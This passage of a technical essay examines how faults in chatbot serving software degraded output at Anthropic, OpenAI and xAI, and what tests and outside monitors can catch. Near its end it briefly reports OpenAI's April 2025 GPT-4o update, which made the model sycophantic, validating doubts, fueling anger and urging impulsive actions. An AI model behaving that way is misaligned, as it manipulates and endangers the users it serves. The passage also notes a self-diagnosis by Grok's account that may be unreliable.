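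Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports then suggested that Opus 3 had it too, and Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact top-k. Its engineers found that the exact version was no longer as slow as it once was, so the approximate version saved little time.

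Anthropic's bug is the best evidence that a broken filter, the leading candidate for ChatGPT's nonsense, can get into a commercial chatbot. The bug depended on batch size and configuration, as the theory requires. But its effects count somewhat against the theory, because Claude stayed coherent enough that Anthropic's tests missed the problem. If OpenAI's filter was dropping good tokens, it must have dropped them far more often than Anthropic's did, or GPT-4 must have been much worse at recovering. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude lost its top token, so it's impossible to tell how much more often OpenAI's filter would have had to fail.

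### Why Anthropic took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began.

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and used a canary release, which exposes a small group to the change first. None of this caught the faults. Test scores varied too much from run to run to reveal a small drop, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake and still got the answer right, which hides a fault from any test that looks only at final answers.

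Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed its engineers. They had limited access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't simply read through bad replies to look for a pattern. OpenAI's engineers had an easier task in February 2024 because users had publicly posted many of ChatGPT's nonsensical replies.

The faults overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the combined complaints looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. The compiler fault was erratic even on its own, and a prompt that failed once might work the next time. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, or whether an engineer had turned on a debugging tool.

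### Later complaints about coding tools

OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex that autumn. Complaints grew around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI's usage figures showed nothing wrong. In late October the company assigned a group of engineers to spend a week only looking for causes. Tibo reports that they found a number of smaller faults rather than a single large one.

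The clearest case was the bug in constrained sampling that made answers switch language. It produced sequences of tokens unlike those in the model's training data, and OpenAI estimates that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In the example OpenAI published, a technical answer changes from English to Korean for its last sentence, which gives sensible advice about the same piece of code. One disturbance was enough to change the language, but the model still wrote coherently in the new one. In ChatGPT's mixed-language replies of 2024, by contrast, the Spanish and French appeared in fragments and the text no longer made sense.

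Codex also did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's older hardware. Engineers ran the same tests on every type of machine in the fleet. They also trained a statistical model that used details such as hardware, time of day and software version to predict whether users would come back. Both methods linked the older machines to worse results, though the statistical model did so less clearly, and OpenAI stopped using those machines. It hasn't said how large the gap was or what caused it. OpenAI's findings are evidence that the machine handling a request could affect the quality of the answer, even though no user had seen gibberish in this case.

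The investigation also ruled out some possible causes. For instance, requests to the model had gained two extra newline characters, but the engineers concluded that this did not affect its performance.

Complaints about a chatbot getting worse don't have to involve kernels at all. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code reported a decline again, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

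- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to make it faster and cheaper for users to resume sessions that had been idle for over an hour, by deleting the old reasoning once. A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
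- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that its inference layer worked properly throughout, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were unaffected. Much as in 2025, the trouble lasted for weeks and affected only some users. A user who notices a decline cannot tell whether a faulty kernel or a changed instruction caused it. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it, just as an old workaround had hidden the top-k bug.

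### Gibberish again in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok began getting strings of unrelated words. One asked for a PDF and received paragraphs that started "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). The problem appeared in a version called Grok Lite, and no similar reports came from people using Grok inside the social network X. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page, but journalists at TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem.

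The only explanation came in a post that called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch" and said that xAI's status page showed every service as fully operational. The American Bazaar treats the post as a statement from the company. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* attributes it to the official Grok account replying to a user, and points out that a chatbot is no authority on its own malfunctions. If Grok wrote the post, neither the diagnosis nor the claim about the status page is very reliable.

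The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents. According to an AI-written summary in its *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and the problem is over. The summary gives no cause, and no technical explanation from xAI has turned up since.

Grok's gibberish was different from ChatGPT's. The quoted fragments use common English words, correctly spelled, but have no grammar even at the start. Another reply began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". ChatGPT's bad answers mostly opened well and kept nouns and verbs roughly in place. A fault that damages every token from the beginning, such as logits that no longer depend on the earlier text, would fit Grok better than a filter that fails now and then. That is a guess from a few fragments, which don't establish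 that the serving software was at fault. If Grok Lite ran its own model, bad weights could have produced the same output.

OpenAI had a milder problem five days earlier. IsDown, a site that collects status notices from many companies, reproduces an OpenAI notice of 14 August about the model GPT-5.6 Terra in *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). For about ten and a half hours, some requests intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers, or answers with "unexpected content". OpenAI did not state the share of requests affected or the cause, which could have been a faulty kernel, a routing mistake or something else.

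### How the incidents compare

The table compares these cases with ChatGPT's. It gives the time from the start of each fault to its repair or reversal where the company has reported both.

| Incident | Trigger | Share affected | What users saw | Time to repair | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Optimization; kernels wrong in some GPU configurations | Not given | Obvious nonsense | Probably within a day | Seven sentences |
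| Claude misrouting, 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8%, rising to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | Worse answers | 30 days to the first fix | Detailed |
| Claude stray characters, 2025 | Wrong configuration and a performance optimization | Not given; a "small subset" of users | Odd foreign words, broken code | 3 to 8 days | Detailed |
| Claude top-k fault, 2025 | New sampling code exposed a compiler bug | Not given | Worse answers | 9 to 18 days | Detailed, with code |
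| Codex language switches, 2025 | Bug in constrained sampling | Under 0.25% of sessions | Change of language mid-answer | Start not given | Detailed |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Three changes to the product, not the inference software | Not given | Forgetful or weaker work | 4 to 34 days | Detailed |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, August 2026 | Not given | Not given | Malformed or unexpected answers | About 10.5 hours | Brief notice |
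| Grok, August 2026 | Not given | Not given | Word salad | Not given | None beyond the "glitch" post |

Faults that filled whole replies with nonsense got attention within hours. Reports from ChatGPT's users led OpenAI to investigate on the day of the change, and the press covered Grok's gibberish a day after the first reports. Faults that only made answers worse lasted between nine days and about a month, except for the instruction to keep replies short, which Anthropic removed after four days because it was already investigating.

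Users seem to expose a serving fault quickly only when it is both obvious and frequent. A Thai greeting in an English answer is as odd as anything ChatGPT wrote, yet the fault lasted eight days in Sonnet 4, probably because it was rare. A user will probably ignore one foreign word in a good answer but post a screenshot of an answer that is all nonsense. Codex's language switches were just as easy to see and just as rare, and OpenAI tracked them down only while looking for something else.

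Eight incidents at three companies are too few to separate these influences. ChatGPT also had far more users than Claude Code, so even a rare fault would have produced more complaints there. Anthropic's faults were harder to recognize because they overlapped.

The companies explained the subtle faults much more fully than the obvious ones. Anthropic's two accounts and OpenAI's report on Codex all followed weeks of complaints from paying programmers, many of whom suspected the companies had deliberately made their products worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the anger over Claude nine days before Anthropic published its second account. The three bouts of gibberish or malformed text ended quickly, and so did the pressure to explain them. OpenAI's seven sentences about February 2024 are the fullest explanation any of those three received.

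OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5.6 Terra problem in a notice, but the other incidents became public because users complained. If users didn't notice a fault that slightly lowered accuracy on a small part of a fleet, it would be missing from this table and both surveys, and the company responsible might not know about it either.

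## What release tests and outside monitoring can catch

OpenAI has not disclosed how it tested the February 2024 optimization, whether it first tried the change on a small share of traffic, or whether any automatic monitor was checking ChatGPT's replies. But the candidate faults are specific enough to work out what each of the usual checks would have caught or missed.

### Tests before release

The code that picks the next token is probably the easiest part of the serving stack to test. Its core is typically a few dozen lines long, according to *DiFR*. With the logits, settings and random seed fixed, only one token is correct, so engineers can write a unit test, which runs the code on its own and compares the result with a known answer.

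An engine might choose each token by adding a random number to every logit and picking the highest total. If the logits for "hot", "salty", "thin" and "seven" are 5, 4, 2 and 0, and one seed adds 0.1, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the totals at temperature 1 are 5.1, 5.5, 2.3 and −0.2, so correct code returns "salty". A test with only this seed would miss a filter that wrongly dropped "hot", because "salty" has the highest total either way. But correct code should return "hot" with about 70% of seeds, so if the filter always dropped it, a test with ten seeds would miss the fault only about once in 180,000 tries.

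A unit test of the sampling code would have exposed a broken filter or an error in drawing a token in February 2024, but only if it ran on a GPU configuration that had the fault. Anthropic's top-k bug, for example, did not occur on ordinary processors, so a test on an engineer's own computer would have passed. A unit test also uses logits that an engineer typed in, so if ChatGPT's real logits were wrong, its sampling code would have passed on every machine.

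Engineers can check the logits by running the same prompts through the optimized engine and a reference implementation, much as Ekka does for individual components. They have to allow for rounding, but an error that turns replies into nonsense should stand out. They also have to repeat the comparison for every configuration. Four types of GPU, four ways of arranging them and ten batch sizes would mean 160 runs per model, which a company of OpenAI's size could automate. The comparison still wouldn't test the step that OpenAI blamed, which comes just after the logits are computed.

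*DiFR* describes a test that covers both parts. The reference implementation processes a finished reply with the same seed that the engine used, and computes which token it would have picked at each position. Each token's score is the gap between the highest total at that position and the total for the token in the reply. In the soup example, "salty" scores 0. "Hot" scores 0.4, which rounding might explain, and "thin" scores 3.2, which is almost certainly too large for rounding to explain. The test is fast because the reference can process every position of a finished reply at once.

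With correctly working software, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers simulated a bug that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. They detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores hid the milder top-2 version among the normal differences between types of GPU, but counting only the largest gaps solved this. With 10,000 tokens, or about 33 replies of 300 tokens, they could separate buggy from correct output perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

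This check would have had the best chance of any pre-release check of catching the February 2024 fault, because it doesn't require guessing which kernel is at fault. *DiFR* appeared only in November 2025, but OpenAI already had the weights and presumably the older kernels that the optimization replaced.

### How many questions a benchmark needs

A benchmark run gives the new version a set of questions and compares its score with the old one's. This works well for large drops and badly for small ones. Suppose the true accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. Engineers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of questions needed for each version is

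$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.89 \times 0.11)}{(0.90 - 0.89)^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much right and wrong answers vary by chance. The difference in accuracy is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many questions.

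Few benchmarks are that long. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. A 500-question test could reliably detect a fall from 90% only if the score dropped to about 84% or lower.

Giving both versions the same questions makes a drop in accuracy easier to detect, because only the questions on which they differ matter. If the new version gets 2% of the questions newly wrong and 1% newly right, about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the one-point drop. Floating-point noise and random sampling reduce this advantage by turning some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

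A benchmark could have missed ChatGPT's nonsense, even though the failure was much more serious than a one-point drop in score. Many benchmarks ask for a single letter as the answer, and the curtain reply was sensible for about its first 160 tokens. Many also use greedy decoding, which skips the random draw. To catch the fault, a benchmark would have needed long answers, ChatGPT's normal sampling settings and the affected GPUs.

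After its 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would continuously run quality checks on its production systems. Checks on production systems address the hardware problem directly, because the faulty configurations are there.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives a change to a small share of traffic so that engineers can look for trouble before everyone gets it. If 0.8% of replies are visibly broken, the chance that *n* replies all look fine is 0.992 to the power *n*. It falls to 5% when

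$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.992} \approx 373$$

so 373 replies give a 95% chance of including at least one broken one. Even if each of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users had sent only one message a week, a canary with 1% of the traffic would have produced 373 replies in under four minutes.

The 0.8% figure matches the early share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests. Those replies were worse but seldom obviously broken, so reading 373 replies might have revealed nothing. The calculation applies only if a person or program can recognize a bad reply.

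The canary must also include the hardware with the fault. If none of its machines has the faulty configuration, it will produce no broken replies, however many are checked. The share of requests affected by Anthropic's misrouting also differed sharply between platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a sample would have needed about 1,660 requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, the share was below 0.0004%, so the same chance would have required at least 750,000 requests.

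A lightly used canary runs smaller batches than the rest of the fleet, so a fault that needs large batches may appear only after the full rollout. Testers can address this by running each configuration at normal load and counting its replies separately. At 373 replies each, 30 configurations would need 11,190 replies, which is still very little traffic for ChatGPT. If OpenAI did run a canary in February 2024, it may have left out the faulty configurations, ended too early or lacked any check on the text.

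### Live monitors and rollback

Server logs record a page of nonsense as a completed answer, so a monitor has to check the text or its token probabilities to catch the failure.

The simplest tests look for characters that don't belong. Anthropic added such tests to its deployment process after stray characters appeared in Claude's replies. They would have caught little of ChatGPT's nonsense, which consisted mostly of ordinary Latin letters. A language detector might have caught some of the Spanglish. But Popular Science quotes the line "Or submarine-else que quesieras que dove in-toe?", and a detector that assigns one language to a whole reply could easily label such a reply English. Many users also ask for translations, so a sudden rise in language switches on one type of machine would be much stronger evidence of a fault than a single switch.

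Improbable tokens are a better signal. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, or 0.35 for "hot" and 5.35 for "seven". If the software samples correctly at temperature 1, the average surprisal in the soup example should be about 0.74. If a filter always dropped "hot", the average would rise to about 1.65. This monitor adds little computation because the engine has already computed the logits, and it would have been suited to detecting a faulty filter or an overly random draw. It fails if the logits are wrong, because the bad tokens then have high computed probabilities. Detecting that fault would require a copy of the model on different hardware to rescore a sample of the replies.

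A monitor limits the damage only if engineers can act on its alarm, usually by rolling back to the previous version. A rollback is quick when the alarm points to one change, but Anthropic's overlapping faults took days or weeks to reverse. OpenAI apparently fixed the problem little more than an hour after its first notice, so an automatic alarm could have saved mostly the time before that notice. OpenAI hasn't said how long that was.

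### Testing a service from outside

Customers and researchers can't run most of these checks because they see only what the service returns. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the versions compared in the 2023 study were openly different.

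In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed *Model Equality Testing*, a two-sample test of whether a service's replies come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the model. An auditor collects replies from both and measures how similar they are, for instance by counting the positions where two replies have the same token. If replies from different sources are less alike than replies from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that a third of the Llama services Gao, Liang and Guestrin audited deviated from the reference weights.

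Later methods made such tests cheap enough to run all the time. Some services return the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their team send the letter "x", ask for one token, and average each token's log-probability over repeated requests, because floating-point noise makes the values fluctuate. They compare the averages from two periods. If "hot" moved from −0.35 to −0.45 and "salty" from −1.35 to −1.15, the average absolute difference would be 0.15. To check whether that is more than noise, they shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

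This was tried on 290 altered versions of five small models. The AUC in the table is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | What it uses | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
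| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

They also watched 189 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only after a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because the providers confirmed none of them.

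*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from output text alone. The method avoids log-probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. It uses prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so a service at temperature zero sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. After even a small change to the model, one token usually becomes clearly more likely and the other stops appearing. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best rival that used only text reached 0.88 for $67.

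The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a token appears or disappears, but it produces many false alarms when there are few samples. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples all show the same one 25% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ten samples. The researchers instead averaged the differences over five prompts. Of the 53 endpoints they watched for 23 days, eight changed. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

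Honest providers also use different settings, which can set off false alarms. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for this. It scores each reply by its surprisal under the advertised model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still very unusual. With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 ordinary endpoints. When another model secretly answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, detected none of the main substitutions on short replies when adjusted to tolerate the same range of settings.

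Tests that examine only the first token probably would not have caught ChatGPT's nonsense, because many bad replies began well. Log-probabilities come from the logits, so they could have looked normal if the fault was in the filter or the draw. The text-only monitoring counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and OpenAI probably fixed its fault within a day. *API-TAIL* tests for a minority of strange replies, which suits the incident much better, but it needs the model's weights, and GPT-4's are secret.

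All these methods also test APIs, but OpenAI's notice named only ChatGPT, and an API test can miss a problem in a product. For example, the blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026) reports that the API was not the source of the Claude Code complaints of 2026. An outside monitor on the API could therefore have shown nothing unusual while Claude Code's users were getting worse answers.

### Backend identifiers

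A provider could tell its customers when the serving stack changes. OpenAI's API has a field for this called system_fingerprint, which represents the backend configuration a model runs with. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Chat*, customers can use the field with a fixed seed to notice backend changes that might affect whether replies are repeatable. The page now marks the field as deprecated and optional, so it is a poor basis for a monitor.

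Even a reliable fingerprint could show only that a configuration had changed, not that the new one was faulty, and customers have to trust the provider to update the fingerprint. A fault that depends on batch size could also appear and disappear while the fingerprint stayed the same.

The same page describes a field that might be more useful for detecting a sampling fault. The API can return the log-probability of the token it chose, but it returns −9999 if that token was not among the 20 most likely. Correct sampling sometimes picks a token outside the top 20, but a sudden rise in −9999s would suggest that the software was choosing badly from good logits. If the fault of February 2024 had reached the API, a customer who recorded this value might have noticed the problem.

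### Why an outside test seldom identifies the cause

Different causes can have the same effect on the text. A kernel that halves every logit gives the same probabilities as a temperature of 2, so nobody can tell the two apart from the replies, however many they collect. New weights, a changed system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model) and a faulty kernel can all change how often some words appear. A two-sample test measures that difference regardless of its cause.

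Outside tests can raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones. The provider advertised the right model, but the endpoint adds its own system prompt. When the test did not allow for penalties on repeated words, it flagged the model developer's own endpoint in up to 26.9% of audits. *DiFR* checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B and found that three differed noticeably from the reference. Two of the three were using an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

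Some changes also affect the text too little to be detected reliably. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that small changes in temperature were detected no better than by chance. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, an auditor could recognize weights compressed to 4 bits with some models and prompts but not with others.

An auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause. In one of the log-probability records, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggested that the tokenizer was the cause. Comparing providers that serve the same open weights can also help, because a change at only one of them is unlikely to come from the published model. Auditors usually can't make this comparison for a closed model like GPT-4, so they depend on the provider to explain what happened. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and their team asked about suspected changes in 2025, xAI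 and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

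## Whether a serving change is a behavior update for every copy

On 20 February 2024, some copies of ChatGPT began producing nonsense, although their weights had almost certainly not changed. The idea that a change to the serving stack is a behavior update for every copy of a model at once is only partly right. Safety engineers have long dealt with faults that appear in many copies of a machine at once, and their definitions help show which part is right.

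### A systematic failure with a shared cause

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronics and software in safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. Its categories make sense for any machine that runs software, though the standard doesn't govern ChatGPT, which is not safety equipment.

One category is random hardware failure, which EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* defines as a failure that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. The other is systematic failure, which the standard defines as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", a definition reproduced in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014). Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* adds, from an ISO report, that a systematic failure is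 certain to happen whenever certain conditions hold.

OpenAI's account describes a systematic failure. The kernels gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations. The problem began on the day of an optimization and ended with a fix. A worn-out chip would have garbled the answers from one machine, starting at a random time. In an overview of the standard, its publisher, IEC (2022), lists both software errors and modifications as sources of systematic failure. The overview also cites a study of 34 incidents with industrial control systems, which found that changes made after the system went into use were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents.

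A deterministic fault can still produce nonsense that comes and goes, because the fault occurs only under certain conditions, which users can't see. If a kernel fails only on four GPUs with a batch of more than 32 requests, a user's chance of a bad answer depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Sampling adds more variety. A filter that always drops "hot" will still produce "salty" in one reply and "thin" in another.

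Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected to the definitions on the grounds that a stray particle can flip a bit in memory at random without any hardware degrading, and asked how anyone could eliminate a failure by documenting it. Sun, Huang and other researchers simulated such bit flips in their experiments, and these do fit the standard's categories awkwardly. But ChatGPT's case suggests how documentation could eliminate a failure, since a written rule against running the new kernels on certain arrangements of GPUs would have prevented the nonsense without any change to the code.

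Whether the episode was also a common-cause failure depends on the definition, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* notes that none is generally accepted. It quotes the definition in IEC 61508, which requires "concurrent failures of two or more separate channels" (parallel units that do the same job) and a failure of the whole system as a result. Several copies of ChatGPT presumably did fail together, but the unaffected copies kept working and the service as a whole stayed up. The nuclear industry's definition fits better, since it requires only that a shared cause put two or more components in a faulty state at about the same time.

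They also divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that makes several units vulnerable to the root cause. Here the root cause was a bug in the kernels, and the coupling factor was the same software running on the same kind of GPU configuration. A copy with only that software or only that configuration would presumably have worked properly.

### Why identical copies give no protection

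Engineers often install a spare unit so that one breakdown doesn't stop the service. This works well if the units fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen give a common formula for two units when either can do the job alone. The average chance that both are out of action is about

$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which a unit develops a hidden failure, $\tau$ is the time between inspections, and $\beta$ is the share of failures that hit both units together. Suppose $\lambda\tau$ is 0.02, so each unit has about a 2% chance of failing between inspections. A single unit would then be out of action 1% of the time on average, because a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average.

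| Share of failures that hit both units | Chance that both are out of action |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 1% |

In the last row, the second unit adds nothing. The formula was built for hardware, and software doesn't wear out, so these numbers are only an illustration, but the last row does fit a software bug that every copy meets under the same conditions. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) state in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical copies of a program with identical inputs offer no protection against such failures.

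Their examples come mostly from aviation. The Ariane 5 rocket had two navigation units with the same hardware and software. Both shut down because a number grew too large for the space reserved for it, the backup moments before the active unit, and the rocket was lost. At the British air traffic control company NATS, a latent fault shut down a flight server and then its identical standby, affecting up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, and the crew stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The computers' software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar report.

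The navigation units and servers stopped working, so their failure was obvious, but ChatGPT's faulty copies kept answering. A common safeguard, the watchdog timer, raises an error when a computer stops sending a regular signal. It can catch crashes and endless loops, but a copy of ChatGPT writing fluent nonsense would have passed this check.

A better defense is to run different versions of the software on different copies. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that an older version could run alongside the newest one if the change between them affects only performance, but they advise against it if the new version fixes a safety problem. OpenAI called its change an optimization, so this approach might have suited ChatGPT. Copies with the old kernels would have kept giving sensible answers, but OpenAI would have lost some of the speed or savings it wanted and had to maintain two versions.

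Another method, the recovery block, runs a piece of code, tests the result, and switches to an alternative version if the result fails. Ashmore and colleagues cite an experiment on a naval command system of about 8,000 lines, in which recovery blocks adequately handled 165 of 222 potential failures. A chatbot could similarly fall back on an older sampling kernel, but only if the test could detect a badly chosen token. Separately written versions can also share mistakes. When 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, the programs had more faults in common than independent mistakes would explain.

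A large chatbot fleet already has some hardware diversity, though nobody planned it as a safeguard. This diversity probably limited the damage in February 2024, because the kernels failed only in certain configurations.

### How much of the fleet was affected

The available evidence does not show that the fault affected every copy. The number of faulty copies depended on how many had received the optimization and how many of those ran in a vulnerable configuration, and OpenAI has disclosed neither figure. For example, if 80% of copies had received the optimization and 10% of those ran in a vulnerable configuration, 8% of all copies would have been faulty.

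The share of users who encountered the fault depends on how ChatGPT assigned messages to copies. If it sent each message to a random copy, a user who sent ten messages would have had a 57% chance of reaching a faulty copy at least once. If it kept sending each user to the same copy, about 8% of users would have reached a faulty copy every time and everyone else would have noticed nothing. The transcripts are compatible with either method.

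The copies that worked properly may also have changed, though only slightly. New kernels usually round numbers differently, and in Horace He's experiment rounding differences were enough to vary the wording. If the optimization had this effect, it was a behavior update for every copy that received it, but in most configurations it would have changed only the choice of words.

The main difference between a new kernel and new weights is that a new kernel can ruin one copy's answers and leave another's as good as before, while new weights change all the copies that load them in roughly the same way. Knowing that a serving change has reached the whole fleet therefore isn't enough to know how it has affected each copy.

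### Four readings of the episode

Many engineers would call this an ordinary outage. OpenAI reported it on its status page, probably fixed it within 80 minutes of the first notice, and gave a cause familiar from other large computer systems. Some of OpenAI's conventional outages have been harder to fix. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many GPU servers from the network. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35% and that the worst period lasted six hours. As in February 2024, a software update had disabled some machines but not others.

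But OpenAI's engineers learned of the two problems differently. In 2025, alerts reached them as soon as the errors began. In 2024, they were responding to users' reports, and the nonsense would have appeared in the server logs as completed answers. Users may also miss a wrong answer if it is plausible. So although the 2024 problem was repaired in the ordinary way, the way it was detected was unusual, and a service could meet every availability target while giving bad answers.

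Gary Marcus drew a broader lesson in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, written while the nonsense was still appearing. He declined to speculate about the cause but argued that these systems had never been stable and that nobody had managed to engineer safety guarantees around them. He called for different technologies that are easier to interpret, maintain and debug. He also repeated an earlier warning to developers and military personnel not to let their chatbots "grow up to generals".

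Engineers can usually specify what a conventional program should output, but a question to a language model, such as one about curtains, has no single correct reply. It is also impossible to predict from a faulty kernel what kind of nonsense a model will write. Even with OpenAI's explanation, at least three kinds of fault could have produced the transcripts.

However, OpenAI reported that the fault was in conventional code, and its engineers found and repaired it. A kernel is much closer to the debuggable technology Marcus wants than to the opaque kind he criticizes. The same kind of error could spoil any calculation on a GPU, such as a weather forecast, and a software error destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket that had no neural network on board. A more interpretable chatbot would still need kernels, and those kernels could still have errors. The episode is therefore poor evidence that neural networks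 are inherently unstable. It better supports the narrower claim that it can be hard to tell from a model's answers whether the underlying software is working properly.

Sasha Luccioni, whose early guess about the cause had been the closest, was more concerned about closed services. Ars Technica quoted her arguing that a black-box API can break when its operator updates a component, along with the tools built on it. She saw an advantage in open-source software because its users can find and fix the problem.

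OpenAI's public assurances had not covered this risk. When some users complained in 2023 that its models were getting worse, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick replied that the API doesn't change without notice and that "The models are static there." Willison, in *The API does not just change without us telling you*, pointed out that this applied to the API and not to ChatGPT. Kilpatrick's word "static" also described the models, not the software that runs them. If OpenAI replaces the kernels and leaves the weights alone, the answers may change even though the model is still static in the usual sense.

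Open engines have similar bugs, though, and vLLM's error with Gemma 3 went unexplained for months although anyone could read the code. Their main advantage is that a company running its own engine can pin a version, meaning keep using the one it has tested, and inspect the next version before switching. But a pinned version keeps its bugs and security holes, and it may fail on the GPUs the company buys next year. People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting service get little of this control. ChatGPT's failure is also an imperfect example of the risk to other companies' tools, since nothing published shows that it affected the API.

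The last reading is that developers should test and version the whole deployed system, meaning the weights and the software, settings and hardware that run them. A developer who tests a model in one engine and serves it in another hasn't tested what users will get. This reading has the most support, much of it from outside the episode. For example, Pape and colleagues found that changing only the engine can make a model much worse at math and alter its resistance to prompts meant to bypass its safety training.

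A version number for the whole system would have to cover the weights, tokenizer, kernels, number format, sampling settings, hidden instructions and GPU configuration. Two copies of GPT-4 on different machines would then count as different versions. If ChatGPT had attached such a number to each reply in February 2024, the users who posted screenshots could have shown within minutes which configurations were failing.

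The obvious objection to treating every serving change as a behavior update is the amount of testing it would require. An operator with 30 configurations and 20 serving changes a month would have 600 combinations to test, and most of the changes would affect only wording. If each combination required a full set of safety tests, the operator would have a strong reason to put off useful improvements or to stop counting small changes as new versions. A more practical rule would be to compare every changed version automatically with a trusted one, and to repeat the full tests only when the difference is larger than rounding can explain. Some faults would still get through, because a small numerical error can have a large effect on the text.

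### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Unlike the February 2024 serving change, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights. It made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

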